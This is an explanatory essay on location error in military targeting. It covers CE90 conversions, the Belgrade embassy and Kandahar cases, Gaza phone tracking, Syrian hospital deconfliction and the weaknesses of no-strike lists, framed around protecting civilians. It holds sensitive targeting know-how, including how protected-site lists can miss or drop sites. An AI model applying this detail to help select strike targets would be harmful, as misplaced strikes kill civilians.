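The remaining scatter is usually measured by circular error 90% (CE90), the radius of a circle around the recorded point that should contain the true point nine times in ten. With a CE90 of 20 metres, there is a one in ten chance that the true point is more than 20 metres away, and the CE90 alone does not show how much farther away it could be.

A record that gives a location error only as "20 m" is ambiguous because it does not state what percentage of cases fall within that radius. It could be the 90% radius or the circular error probable (CEP), which Air Force planners also use and which is the radius that contains half the cases. If the errors follow a circular normal distribution, the 90% radius is 1.82 times the 50% radius, so 20 metres at 50% is about 36 metres at 90%.

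Vertical accuracy is given separately as linear error 90%, the distance above or below the stated height within which the true height should fall nine times in ten. Floors are about 3 metres apart, so with a vertical error of 10 metres an analyst cannot tell a ground-floor workshop from the flats above it. Height errors can also cause horizontal ones. When an analyst takes a position from a single image shot at 45 degrees, a 30-metre error in ground height moves the point 30 metres sideways. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, the true point falls within both 90% limits only 81% of the time. *Target Location Error 90* (Wood, 2016) includes a US Army diagram of a stricter measure, a single three-dimensional volume that holds 90% of the computed positions.

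All these figures apply to the object that the analyst measured, even if it is the wrong one. A record could correctly give a CE90 of 5 metres for the roof of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although the building the planners wanted was 300 metres away.

### Who may measure a coordinate

For weapons that steer to a coordinate, the US military restricts who may measure the coordinate from imagery and which tools they may use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation* (2009), since replaced by a newer version, requires the analyst to be certified by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces the military's maps and imagery analysis, or by a programme that the NGA has accredited. A tool passes validation only if its positions and its error estimates both stay within stated limits. The analyst must understand and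 report the errors in both the source image and the measurement. Later processes are supposed to carry these figures forward, but the figures are lost if software drops them when it imports a record.

The 2009 version also ended an exemption for forward observers and air controllers. From then on they needed certification to measure coordinates for weapons, whether they did it in a headquarters, a cockpit or a fighting position.

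The rule does not cover methods that bypass NGA-validated tools, such as reading a position off a GPS receiver. Commands could also keep using coordinates measured before 31 August 2006 at their own discretion, subject to review on the normal schedule. A reviewer who sees "mensurated" in an inherited database should therefore ask for the date of measurement and the operator's certification.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

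In March 1999 US intelligence officers began to consider the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms agency as a target. They had its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but no coordinates. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet testified that staff then consulted commercial maps from 1989 and 1996 and a US government map from 1997. None showed the headquarters, and none showed the Chinese embassy at its current location. An official explained in a Pentagon briefing (USINFO's *Transcript*) that the government map also had no street numbers.

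An intelligence officer then adapted two land navigation techniques, intersection and resection, to street addresses. Intersection locates a distant point where lines of sight from known positions cross, and resection locates the observer from known landmarks. The officer used the numbering on a parallel street to estimate where number 2 should be, according to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*. That can work only if both streets are numbered from the same end and at about the same rate. The officer picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. In its explanation to China, the US government conceded that the technique was "totally inappropriate for precision targeting", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015).

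The estimate might have done no harm with a warning attached. At three CIA meetings to review the proposal, nobody questioned or even described the method. The target package went out without a warning, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. Their database check was not independent, because it compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had entered from the same package.

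They also searched for sensitive sites nearby. Every database that listed the embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away, although US officials had visited the new building several times. A 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite images didn't help, because they showed no flag or seal on the building.

One officer did doubt the location, because he remembered seeing a few years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples to tell them. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for training before he could pass it on, unaware that the building was on the strike list. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was due that night. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the aircraft was on its way. The people there recalled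 thinking he meant that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the arms agency, even if it was not the headquarters. His doubt existed only in phone calls and people's memories, but if he could have attached it to the target record as a hold, the strike would have had to wait for an answer.

Tenet concluded that anyone who nominates an urban target should state how confident they are in its location and what evidence supports it. Software can enforce this by rejecting any record that omits either one.

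The strike killed three people and injured about 15. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the ICTY prosecutor found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object but advised against an investigation. It thought the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. It did not separately discuss the liability of the officials who supplied the location. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

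The committee's reasoning fits the law on individual crimes, but it does not address whether the United States met its own duty to verify the target. The evidence was also thin, because the committee worked mainly from public documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing. Nearly everything known about the error comes from the government that made it. According to Time, Beijing did not accept the apology.

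### A battery change in Afghanistan

A drone or a soldier on the ground works out a target's position from their own position and the direction and distance to the target. An error of one degree in direction puts the point 35 metres off at two kilometres and 175 metres off at ten. An error in the observer's own position shifts the calculated point by the same amount.

On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, a US air controller reportedly sent a bomber his own position instead of the target's. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post article, attributes the account to an unnamed senior defence official. The controller used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the location of a Taliban outpost, first in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet, then in decimal degrees for a B-52. After he recorded the second result, the receiver's battery died. When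 he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own coordinates, and he passed those to the B-52 crew.

The bomb hit a command post of US troops and their Afghan allies. It killed three American soldiers and wounded Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates named interim leader later that day. Loeb reports five Afghan dead. Local fighters and Karzai's brother put the number at about 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. That article's own unnamed officials also blamed the battery change. Central Command had not published its findings when either article appeared. Time's later *The Curse of Friendly Fire* says the receiver itself transmitted the position to the aircraft. The two earlier reports say the controller relayed it, which would mean that a person handled the wrong numbers without recognising them.

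The coordinates were probably accurate to within metres and were in the format the crew had asked for, but they marked the receiver's own position instead of the target's. The official cited by Loeb called the mistake understandable under stress and saw a training problem. Training would help, but a receiver that replaces the target's position with its own can easily mislead a tired user, and a label on the screen would have cost very little. Having the crew read the coordinates back would not have caught the error, because they would have repeated the same wrong numbers, but a separate distance and direction to the target would have exposed it. Software can run a similar check by comparing each incoming point with the sender's known position and imposing a hold if the two match.

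### Phone locations in Gaza

A phone location shows where the device is, but the person of interest may be somewhere else. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, two of which rely on phone locations. One monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza in October 2023 by tracking more than a million phones, and coloured a map of 620 sections by how many residents had left. The other, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a person the military has marked as a target enters a particular place, often a family home.

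Human Rights Watch argues that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough, alone, for precision attacks, but it gives no error figures. It also argues that a phone is a poor proxy for its owner, because people in a war zone often change phones and numbers. The accuracy argument is strongest for cell towers, which may place a phone only somewhere in a neighbourhood. It is weaker for GPS, which is often accurate to a few metres outdoors, although it does worse inside buildings and gives little indication of which floor a phone is on. The problem of changed phones remains however accurate the location is, because a handset's position doesn't establish whether a fighter or his sister is carrying it.

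The evacuation map was too coarse to show whether a particular house was empty. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, so an average section was about 0.6 square kilometres. Phones also disappeared from the map when they lost power or signal, even if their owners had stayed. This could make a section look evacuated, because Israel had cut Gaza's electricity and its strikes had damaged the phone network. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that few civilians remained. Two people told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that the military's estimates of civilians near a strike combine phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. The footage should help, although drones are poor at counting people indoors.

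The evidence on how the military used these tools is limited. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) relied on official statements, press reports, interviews, and data that the military had apparently published by mistake. It confirmed that the military has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it confirmed no further technical details and could not establish how far staff combined these tools with other intelligence. Human Rights Watch says it sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answers.

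Israel's military, the IDF (2024), has defended its tools in a statement updated in October 2026. It says the tools help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence and can never be the sole basis for a target. It also says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses a variety of methods to estimate civilian harm. These answers address the word "alone" in the criticism, but the statement discusses only two other tools, Habsora and Lavender, and does not mention "Where's Daddy?", the evacuation map or the accuracy of phone locations. Outsiders do not know whether analysts confirm a phone's position by other means before a strike.

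### Descriptions and text read by software

When an informant describes a location as "the second house past the mosque", someone else has to turn that description into a coordinate. The coordinate depends on which mosque the informant meant and which direction they were walking from. The analyst should record the informant's exact words and who converted them into a location, and draw an area that covers every house the description could fit. If the informant can identify the house on a recent image, the analyst can narrow the area, but this doesn't prove that the informant is right about who is inside.

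A language model that extracts locations from reports does the listener's job much faster. It can turn "near the clinic" into the clinic, choose the wrong one of several places called Hoseynabad, or add decimal places that no source contained. The record should therefore include the exact sentence the model took the location from. Until an analyst has found the place in imagery and checked it against that sentence, the point is a lead for further research and should not enter a target list as a position.

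## Calculating whether the possible location includes a protected site

Once a record states what its point marks and how large the error may be, staff can calculate the chance that the true location falls inside a protected site. Simply checking whether the point is inside the outline of a school leaves out the error, so a point 40 metres outside the school wall counts as outside whether the location error is 5 metres or 500.

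It is better to calculate the probability that the true location is inside the school. *An Improved Solution for Restricted and Uncertain TRQ* (2013), a paper on searching databases of moving objects, gives the general formula for this probability, p = ∫ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over the part of the error region (the area in which the true location may lie) that overlaps the school. The probability density f is higher where the true location is more likely to be. If every spot in the error region is equally likely, p is the overlapping area divided by the area of the whole region.

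In the 28-hectare circle around the intercepted radio, for example, a 1.4-hectare school ground has a 5% chance of containing the radio. The formula also works when staff can rule out part of the circle. If a lake fills a quarter of the circle and the radio can't be on the water, the school ground's chance rises to about 7%.

### The circular normal model

For a measured coordinate, small errors are more common than large ones. The usual model is the one behind the earlier calculations of how shots scatter, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ along each axis. If R is the distance between the recorded point and the true one, then

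P(R < r) = 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

Setting this to 0.9 gives r = σ√(2 ln 10), so CE90 = 2.146σ. The chance of an error larger than r is 10 to the power −(r/CE90)², which is easier to work out by hand. It is one in ten when r is one CE90 and one in 10,000 when r is two CE90.

### A school 40 metres from the point

Suppose a record has a CE90 of 100 metres, so σ is about 46.6 metres, and a straight north–south school wall is 40 metres east of the recorded point. If the school ground extends a long way behind the wall, only the eastward error matters. The wall is 0.86σ away, so the chance that the true point lies beyond it is about 20%.

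A small school takes up less of the error region. If its compound is 60 metres square, running from 40 to 100 metres east of the point and from 30 metres north to 30 metres south of it, the true point has an 18% chance of falling within the compound's east-west range and a 48% chance of falling within its north-south range. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance that the true point is inside the compound.

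With a CE90 of 10 metres, the wall is 8.6σ away, and the chance is far below one in a trillion. Changing the CE90 would not change how the pin and the wall look on a map.

School grounds are rarely rectangular. For an irregular outline, software can draw 10,000 random points from the distribution and count how many land inside. When the chance is near 9%, this estimate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. The outline comes from a no-strike list or a map and has its own error. If that error is independent and has a CE90 of 30 metres, it combines with the point's 10-metre error to give √(10² + 30²), or about 32 metres. The chance that the true point lies behind the long wall is then about 0.3%, which is small but no longer negligible.

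### Which radius the record gives

Software can calculate σ from a stated radius only if the share of errors within that radius is specified. This share differs between common measures, which convert as follows under the circular normal model.

| Stated accuracy | Share of errors inside the radius | Multiply by this to get CE90 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular error probable | 50% | 1.82 |
| Horizontal root-mean-square error | 63% | 1.52 |
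| Radius reported by an Android phone | 68% | 1.42 |
| CE90 | 90% | 1 |
| 95% radius | 95% | 0.88 |

The European Space Agency's navigation reference gives the 50% and 63% figures. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards Part 3* (1998) made the 95% radius a US federal measure. The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS), a mapping body, has since dropped it because stating the same accuracy at two confidence levels confused producers and users (ASPRS, 2024).

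The conversion can matter a lot for phone locations. For *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*, Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026) collected 14,727 readings from four Android models. The median radius reported by the phones ranged from under 5 metres outdoors to about 48 metres inside a 28-storey hotel. These radii are the phones' estimates, not measured errors. A 48-metre radius at 68% converts to a CE90 of about 68 metres, which gives a 10% chance that the phone is behind the long school wall. If software treated the 48 metres as a CE90, it would calculate a chance below 4%.

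Some devices don't give enough information for any conversion. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025) notes that the makers of AirTag, SmartTag and Tile have not disclosed the confidence level of the radius they report. When a tag reports a radius of 20 metres, the chance that it is behind the school wall is about 0.9% if that is a 50% radius and one in two million if it is a 95% radius. Staff should assume a 50% radius, which gives the higher chance, until the confidence level is known.

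### A depot at 20 metres and a clinic at 60

In the school calculation, the true point could be anywhere, including on a road or in a garden. Often staff know that the target is a building but not which one. Suppose the two candidates are a depot 20 metres from the recorded point and a clinic 60 metres from it, and staff consider them equally likely before looking at the coordinates. The CE90 is again 100 metres.

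Each building gets a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is its distance from the point. The weight is 0.912 for the depot and 0.437 for the clinic. The probability that the clinic is the true location is its share of the total weight, 0.437/(0.912 + 0.437), or about 32%. Software that matches a point to the nearest building would report the depot without indicating any uncertainty.

In *POIFormer*, Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues (2025) tested how often this kind of matching fails, using records of people's visits to shops, cafes and other places. They matched each position to the place with the nearest centre. On real data from 81 people around Lausanne, Switzerland, the match was right 90% of the time. With added random errors that had a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 22 metres, the figure fell to 69%. In a simulation of Los Angeles, where places are much closer together, it was 26%.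 Measuring to the centre can also miss large or irregular sites. A hospital's wall may be 10 metres from the point while its centre is 150 metres away, so the point would be matched to a kiosk across the road instead.

Their own model, which also uses the time of day and people's habits, chose the right place in Los Angeles 72% of the time and had it among its top five 97% of the time. These results come from visits to places such as cafes, not from military targeting, but they are a good argument for keeping a list of candidates, because even this better matching method would discard the right place in more than a quarter of cases if it kept only its first choice.

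Wu, Chen and Dobra (2026), in *An Object-Oriented Spatial Statistics Approach for Human Activity Space Estimation*, are less concerned about errors in nearest matching, which they use to estimate how people divide their time between buildings and roads. They show that the chance of a wrong match is at most exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is here the distance from the true location to the line where the nearest match changes. They conclude that wrong matches are rare for most GPS readings, because an error of 15 metres is usually small next to the distances people travel. That is reasonable for a study of someone's movements over a month, where a few wrong matches barely alter the result, but it is less reassuring when a single point has to be matched to a single building. If the depot and clinic are 80 metres apart and the true location is the clinic, a point with a CE90 of 100 metres will fall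 nearer the depot about one time in five.

### How much the prior assumption decides

The 32% depends on treating the two buildings as equally likely beforehand. The table gives the clinic's chance for the same distances under other assumptions.

| Clinic's chance before seeing the point | CE90 of 50 metres | CE90 of 100 metres | CE90 of 200 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 11% | 17% |
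| 50% | 5% | 32% | 45% |
| 80% | 17% | 66% | 77% |

The less accurate the point, the closer the result stays to what staff assumed at the start, and at a CE90 of 200 metres the calculation adds very little to that assumption.

Only evidence from an independent source, such as a separate report of fuel tanks in the yard, should lower the clinic's starting probability. Arguing for a low figure because target databases contain few clinics is partly circular. The entry is in the database because someone believed the site was military, and the check is supposed to test that belief.

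The way a map divides buildings can also introduce a hidden assumption. If the map shows the depot as three buildings, each 20 metres from the point, and the software gives each the same starting probability as the clinic, the clinic's chance falls from 32% to 14%, even though nothing on the ground has changed. Software should therefore group buildings by site before it assigns probabilities, and show how the result changes with different starting probabilities.

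### Errors outside the model

The normal model covers only random scatter, not systematic errors or blunders (gross errors) such as a wrong street or town. ASPRS assumes that producers have already removed any significant systematic errors, and says its standard still needs methods for errors that don't follow a normal distribution.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the point is a gross error, and that in that case it gives no information about which of the two buildings the record describes. With a CE90 of 100 metres, this raises the chance that the record describes the clinic only from 32.4% to 32.6% (0.99 × 32.4% + 0.01 × 50%). With a CE90 of 10 metres, the chance is about one in 10³² under the normal model alone, and including the possible gross error raises it to 0.5%, or one in 200. When the CE90 is small, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from gross errors, which the CE90 does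 not cover.

Even 1% may be too low here. A point with a CE90 of 10 metres should miss its true location by 20 metres or more only once in 10,000 times, so a depot 20 metres away is a poor match. If 1% of all such records are gross errors, and these are spread evenly within 500 metres of the true location, the mismatch raises the chance that this record is one of them to about 3.4%. The clinic's chance is then 1.7%. ASPRS requires map producers to treat a difference from a more accurate check survey as a blunder, and investigate it, if it exceeds three times the target error along any axis. Software could apply the same rule when a precise point doesn't fall on the building it is supposed to mark.

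Stated errors can also be too small even when nobody has made a blunder. *Towards Networked One Search Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that locates Wi-Fi devices from a series of satellite-navigation positions. Its reported horizontal uncertainty was only a quarter to a fifth of its actual error, mainly because the calculation did not fully account for errors in those positions. The comparison reprocessed a single log under several noise settings, so it doesn't establish a typical figure. But any system can understate its error if its designers leave out a source of error. If a stated CE90 of 10 metres is really 40 or 50, the chance that the true point is behind the long school wall rises from practically zero to 1.6% or 4.3%.

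Comparing recorded positions with independent ones can reveal such errors. ASPRS requires at least 30 checkpoints from a more accurate source. It also recommends that the average error along each axis stay below a quarter of the target root-mean-square error, because a larger average suggests a shift that affects every point. The maintainers of a targeting database could run a comparable test on buildings whose positions nobody disputes.

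A circle simplifies the error distribution. According to *Standardization within NATO on the Method of Expressing Navigation Accuracies*, real distributions are more often elliptical, but a single radius is easier to state. With a long, thin ellipse that has the same CE90 of 100 metres, the true point would be behind the school wall up to 26% of the time if the long axis pointed at the school, and almost never if it ran parallel to the wall. The record should therefore keep the ellipse if the source provides it.

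Errors also vary from place to place. *Offline Map Matching Based on Localization Error Distribution Modeling* (2025) matched bus and taxi tracks to roads, and generally did better when it estimated the error separately for each part of the city. Several large errors in a row made an older method choose the wrong road. Ten readings from one phone beside a tall building are therefore not independent, and averaging them may produce a wrong location with very little estimated uncertainty.

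### From a probability to a decision

A US radio rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers a type of Wi-Fi device that must not interfere with licensed microwave links. The device must calculate its own position and a 95% uncertainty region. If any part of that region enters a prohibited area, the device must change frequency or stop transmitting within one second. This method doesn't require calculating a probability for each site.

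For the school, a point with a CE90 of 100 metres would get a circle with a radius of 114 metres, and the record would fail the test because the school wall is only 40 metres from the point. The test needs no assumption about which building is more likely, and it would also flag the clinic. However, in a crowded town the circle around a coarse point will nearly always overlap something protected, so staff may have hundreds of records to resolve. They could use the overlap test to decide which records need a person's attention and the probability to decide which to examine first. Neither the overlap test nor the probability detects a gross error.

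The probability also has to stay separate from the estimate of harm to people nearby. The 20% in the school example is the chance that the recorded target is on the school's side of the wall, not the chance that an attack would hurt children. Even if the location were certain and the target were a depot, people in a school 40 metres away could still be in danger, and the proportionality assessment has to include them.

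Multiplying the probability that the clinic is the target by the number of people inside hides the difference between attacking the wrong place and harming people near a lawful target. If 50 people are in the clinic and there is a 32% chance that it is the target, the expected figure is 16 people. The screen would show the same figure if staff expected an attack on a confirmed depot to harm 16 people nearby. The proportionality rule covers people near a lawful target such as the depot. If the target is the clinic itself, there is no military objective to weigh the harm against, and the problem is verifying the target.

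Calculating a low probability doesn't meet the duty to verify, because the calculation uses data already in the record and adds no new information about the site. If an hour with a recent image would show whether the record describes the depot or the clinic, a 1% probability that it describes the clinic doesn't excuse skipping that check. How certain an attacker must be after the feasible checks is a separate and disputed question. Small probabilities also add up when software produces long lists. If each of 1,000 targets had a 1% chance of being a protected site, the list would contain ten protected sites on average.

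## Checking lists of protected sites, and what they leave out

Staff can calculate the chance that a point falls inside a school only if they know the school is there. US and NATO forces get much of this information from no-strike lists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives a detailed public account of how the US lists work. A 2018 edition has replaced it.

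### How a site gets onto the list

Each US regional command keeps the list of protected sites for its region. Staff start by searching the main US target database, which holds protected sites as well as targets. Every facility in it has a category code for its function, and staff use these codes to find hospitals, schools, embassies, dams and similar places. Intelligence agencies, other government departments and allies then nominate sites that the search missed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect some of this information to arrive by fax, by phone or in person. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the approval of nominations, but a command may add an endangered site before anyone has verified it.

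The instruction sorts facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I includes medical facilities, schools, places of worship, embassies, aid organisations, refugee camps, prisons and dams. Category II includes housing, hotels, markets, stadiums, power stations, police stations and banks. The core search includes libraries but leaves out homes unless a command chooses to add them, although both are equally civilian objects in law.

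Coverage also varies by location. If analysts have a target list, they use it to decide where to look for protected sites. If they have neither a target list nor a defined search area, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, other cities in order of size, and finally towns of under 20,000 people. The list of protected sites may therefore have no entries near a target that emerges in a village during a war.

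Sites can also drop off the list. When an enemy takes over a clinic, analysts add a second record with a "hostile" code and keep the original. If the clinic shows no sign of returning to medical use after 12 months, commands should arrange to delete the original record. If the fighters then leave and the doctors come back, the database contains only the military entry, and a check against the no-strike list will find nothing until someone notices that the clinic has reopened. Analysts are supposed to keep deleted sites under review for this reason.

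### Where staff consult the list

Staff compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either one changes, and they must check each target against the latest version before an attack. They also use the list in collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian property around a target. The US version rests on five questions, which in plain words are:

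1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected people, places or hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive for the military advantage expected, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

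The analyst who makes the collateral damage estimate does not identify the target, but only confirms that someone else has. The process stops if nobody has identified the target, but if someone has identified it wrongly, the estimate goes ahead, much as the Belgrade reviews did. This gap is serious because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

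The analyst draws a hazard area around the target and checks a list of protected sites for any inside it. The analyst should also search images for sites that the list lacks, and must tell the commander about the added risk if no image is less than 90 days old. The tables that set the size of the hazard area include an allowance for location error. Experts prepare these tables in advance, so the allowance presumably suits a typical coordinate, and a record with a CE90 of 100 metres would need a wider search.

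NATO also keeps no-strike lists, but its members disagree about what an entry means. NATO (2016) called for particular care with targets near listed sites. The United States objected to the legal reasoning because it derives the duty to limit nearby harm from proportionality, not distinction. The more important disagreement is over when a listed site itself may be attacked. NATO's 2021 text allows this only if the enemy is misusing the site and its original function has ended, so a hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients keeps its protection. The United States rejects this rule because an enemy could then shield a headquarters by putting it in a working hospital. Allies who share software therefore need to know whose rule it applies.

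### How a check can miss a listed site

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want an outline for every protected site, drawn as accurately as the outline of a target. But the list's minimum contents include only one coordinate per site, so a search of the list can miss a large hospital, just as nearest-building matching can. When software has only a point for a site, it should search a radius large enough for that type of site and flag the missing outline.

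When a clinic moves, the list often still shows its old address, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The list then protects a building that may no longer need it, but not the clinic's new one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest recording how long the occupants expect to stay, and software could use that estimate to prompt a new check.

Errors in names and numbers cause other failures. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for coordinates that mark a city centre, several names or numbers for one site, numbers attached to the wrong name, and wrong category codes. If a hospital has two entries, an analyst may correct one and leave the other. Merging entries by name can combine different sites, because clinics in different towns often share a name. A school inside a military base may have the same identification number as the base and differ only in its category code and a suffix.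 Software that matches records by number alone would treat the school as part of the base. A wrong category code is harder to notice, because a clinic coded as a warehouse never appears in the initial search used to build the list.

Units and allies without access to the database receive copies of the list by email, web posting or military message, and these copies can go out of date. A copy sent on Monday won't include a school added on Wednesday. Each check should record which version of the list it used, and software should impose a hold if that version is out of date.

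### Why a missing entry proves so little

Absence from a no-strike list is not evidence of military use. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 buildings, 20 are military and 50 are schools or clinics, and the list contains 45 of those 50. A building picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being military. Excluding the listed buildings leaves 9,955, of which 20 are military, so the chance is still about 0.2%. Nearly all the other unlisted buildings are homes and shops that nobody tried to list.

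Staff may think a building is equally likely to be a depot or a clinic. If the no-strike list contains 90% of clinics and is independent of the target list, the building's absence from it cuts the chance that it is a clinic from 50% to about 9%. In the US system, however, both lists draw on the same database. An analyst who mistook the clinic for a depot would have entered it as a depot, and that mistake would also keep it off the no-strike list, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to such a building. A match with the no-strike list should stop a recommendation, but a search that finds nothing should not resolve any doubt about the building.

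### Notified hospitals in Syria

In some wars, aid groups send the coordinates of their clinics to the warring parties. This is humanitarian notification, which the UN has usually called deconfliction. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up such a system in Syria in 2014. According to the UN inquiry summary reproduced in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, OCHA forwarded the coordinates it received without checking them. The intended recipients were Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. OCHA did not inform armed opposition groups, and it expected Russia to inform the Syrian government.

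A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, found that at least three aid groups had submitted incorrect coordinates. The point for one health centre was about 240 metres off, and the point for a hospital bombed in May 2019 was on an unrelated building about 765 metres away. When the organisation that supported the hospital reviewed its list, it found errors in 14 of its 19 locations, which a pharmacist had logged. The UN had held the list for eight months without querying it. UN officials said that wrong locations had rarely reached the warring parties. Russia's ambassador alleged deliberate disinformation and said some points were up to 10 kilometres off, but the Times showed that some of his claims were false.

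In August 2019 the UN secretary-general set up a board of inquiry into attacks on notified and UN-supported sites. UN News (2020) reported that the board made no legal findings and could not visit Syria because the government did not respond to its requests. The board examined six incidents and attributed five, with varying confidence, to the Syrian government or its allies. BBC News' *Syria War* notes that the government had said terrorists had taken over the sites. The board received no information to support this for the health centre at Rakaya, and found that staff there were still treating patients.

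Wrong coordinates do not explain all of these attacks. The board found that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for two health centres and a child protection centre, and all three were later damaged. OCHA had also given the coalition and Turkey the location of the Nayrab refugee camp near Aleppo, where an attack killed 11 people. The board thought opposition forces had probably fired on the camp, but it had no evidence that they ever received the location.

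Since September 2019, OCHA has plotted each coordinate on a map and asked the aid group to confirm it before sending it on. This would probably catch a 765-metre error, because staff should recognise their own hospital on the map. The board also wanted a standard way of determining coordinates, acknowledgements from recipients, and entries for particular buildings in a refugee camp instead of the whole camp. The UN later convened an expert panel on the system, the *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021).

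### Whether notification exposes hospitals

Many Syrian health workers feared that the system helped their attackers. The Times found that Russian aircraft had bombed four notified hospitals within 12 hours, and health workers called the list a target menu, according to Middle East Eye's *Russia reportedly bombed four Syrian hospitals in 12 hours*. In June 2019, the UN's aid chief, Mark Lowcock, told the Security Council that someone may have used the system to target hospitals (TRT World, *UN investigates how Syrian regime acquired coordinates of Idlib hospitals*, 2019). The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* argues that the UN facilitated attacks. It cites a doctor in Aleppo who refused to share his hospital's location and believed that this was why it survived.

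The evidence that notification caused attacks is suggestive but weak. Other aid workers told the Times they assumed that Russia and Syria could find the hospitals anyway. The newspaper identified 182 notified sites, and Russian or Syrian attacks damaged 27 of them (about 15%) between April and December 2019. Without the figure for similar hospitals that stayed off the list, nobody can tell whether notification raised or lowered the risk.

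The case for notification is strongest when the force receiving it wants to avoid hitting hospitals. An aid group's message may be the only record of a clinic that opened last month. Notification at least removes the excuse of ignorance from a force that attacks hospitals on purpose, which some Syrian aid leaders described as their only remaining hope. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, told the Times that such a system can work if loud and reliable investigations follow each attack. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect objects that dwelling on the system's flaws shifts blame from the attackers to the UN.

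Aid groups are in the best position to judge the risk, and since 2019 they have been able to ask OCHA to notify only certain parties. Their choice was limited, though, because many donors would not support clinics outside the system, according to the head of Idlib's health directorate. When someone checks a target against the list, a clinic may also be missing because its staff were afraid to be on it.

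### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Notification is harder for vehicles than for buildings. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. The IDF found that its forces had not recognised the cars as the charity's and believed Hamas operatives were inside. According to Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza*, observers had seen gunmen near an aid warehouse, communication with the charity had failed, and the fire control centre did not notice pickups joining the convoy. Mediaite's *Israeli Military Investigation Finds ‘Grave Mistakes’ Led To Aid Convoy Strikes* adds that the drone's camera could not pick up the charity's logos at night, and that the unit thought Hamas had seized the cars. The military said the strikes seriously violated its procedures. It dismissed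 two officers and reprimanded two commanders, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

Australia, which lost a citizen in the attack, sent a former defence chief, Mark Binskin, to examine Israel's response. He thought Israeli forces had probably mistaken the convoy's armed guards for Hamas, according to The Independent's *Australia says Israel did not deliberately target World Central Kitchen aid workers*. SBS News reported that he also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. In the Australian foreign ministry's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), the charity replies that its vehicles were marked and that the military knew its movements. Australia then pressed Israel to reform its coordination with aid groups, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Special Adviser report on Israel's response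 to the IDF strikes* (2024). Israel's embassy accused Australia of leaving out crucial facts in its response.

None of these accounts attributes the strikes to a wrong coordinate. The drones struck the cars their crews meant to strike. If the charity is right, the military had information that should have saved the convoy, but the people who decided to strike either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. Software could show notified routes and times beside the drone video, and put a hold on strikes against any vehicle that matches them. Hamas could seize an aid car, as the unit believed it had, but a hold would at least make someone call the charity to check.

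### Maps, registers and websites

Public sources can fill some of the gaps in a no-strike list.

| Source | What it can add | What it often misses | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open maps such as OpenStreetMap | Outlines and labels, with a dated history of edits | Places with few volunteer mappers; recent changes of use | Anyone can edit a label |
| Official school registers | Names, districts, type of school | Informal schools; exact positions | The government controls the entries |
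| Business listings | Private clinics and nurseries; dated photos and reviews | Poor or offline areas; closures | Fake listings and reviews are cheap |
| A site's own website or social media | Recent events and pictures | The position; which branch a page describes | The owner can repost old pictures |

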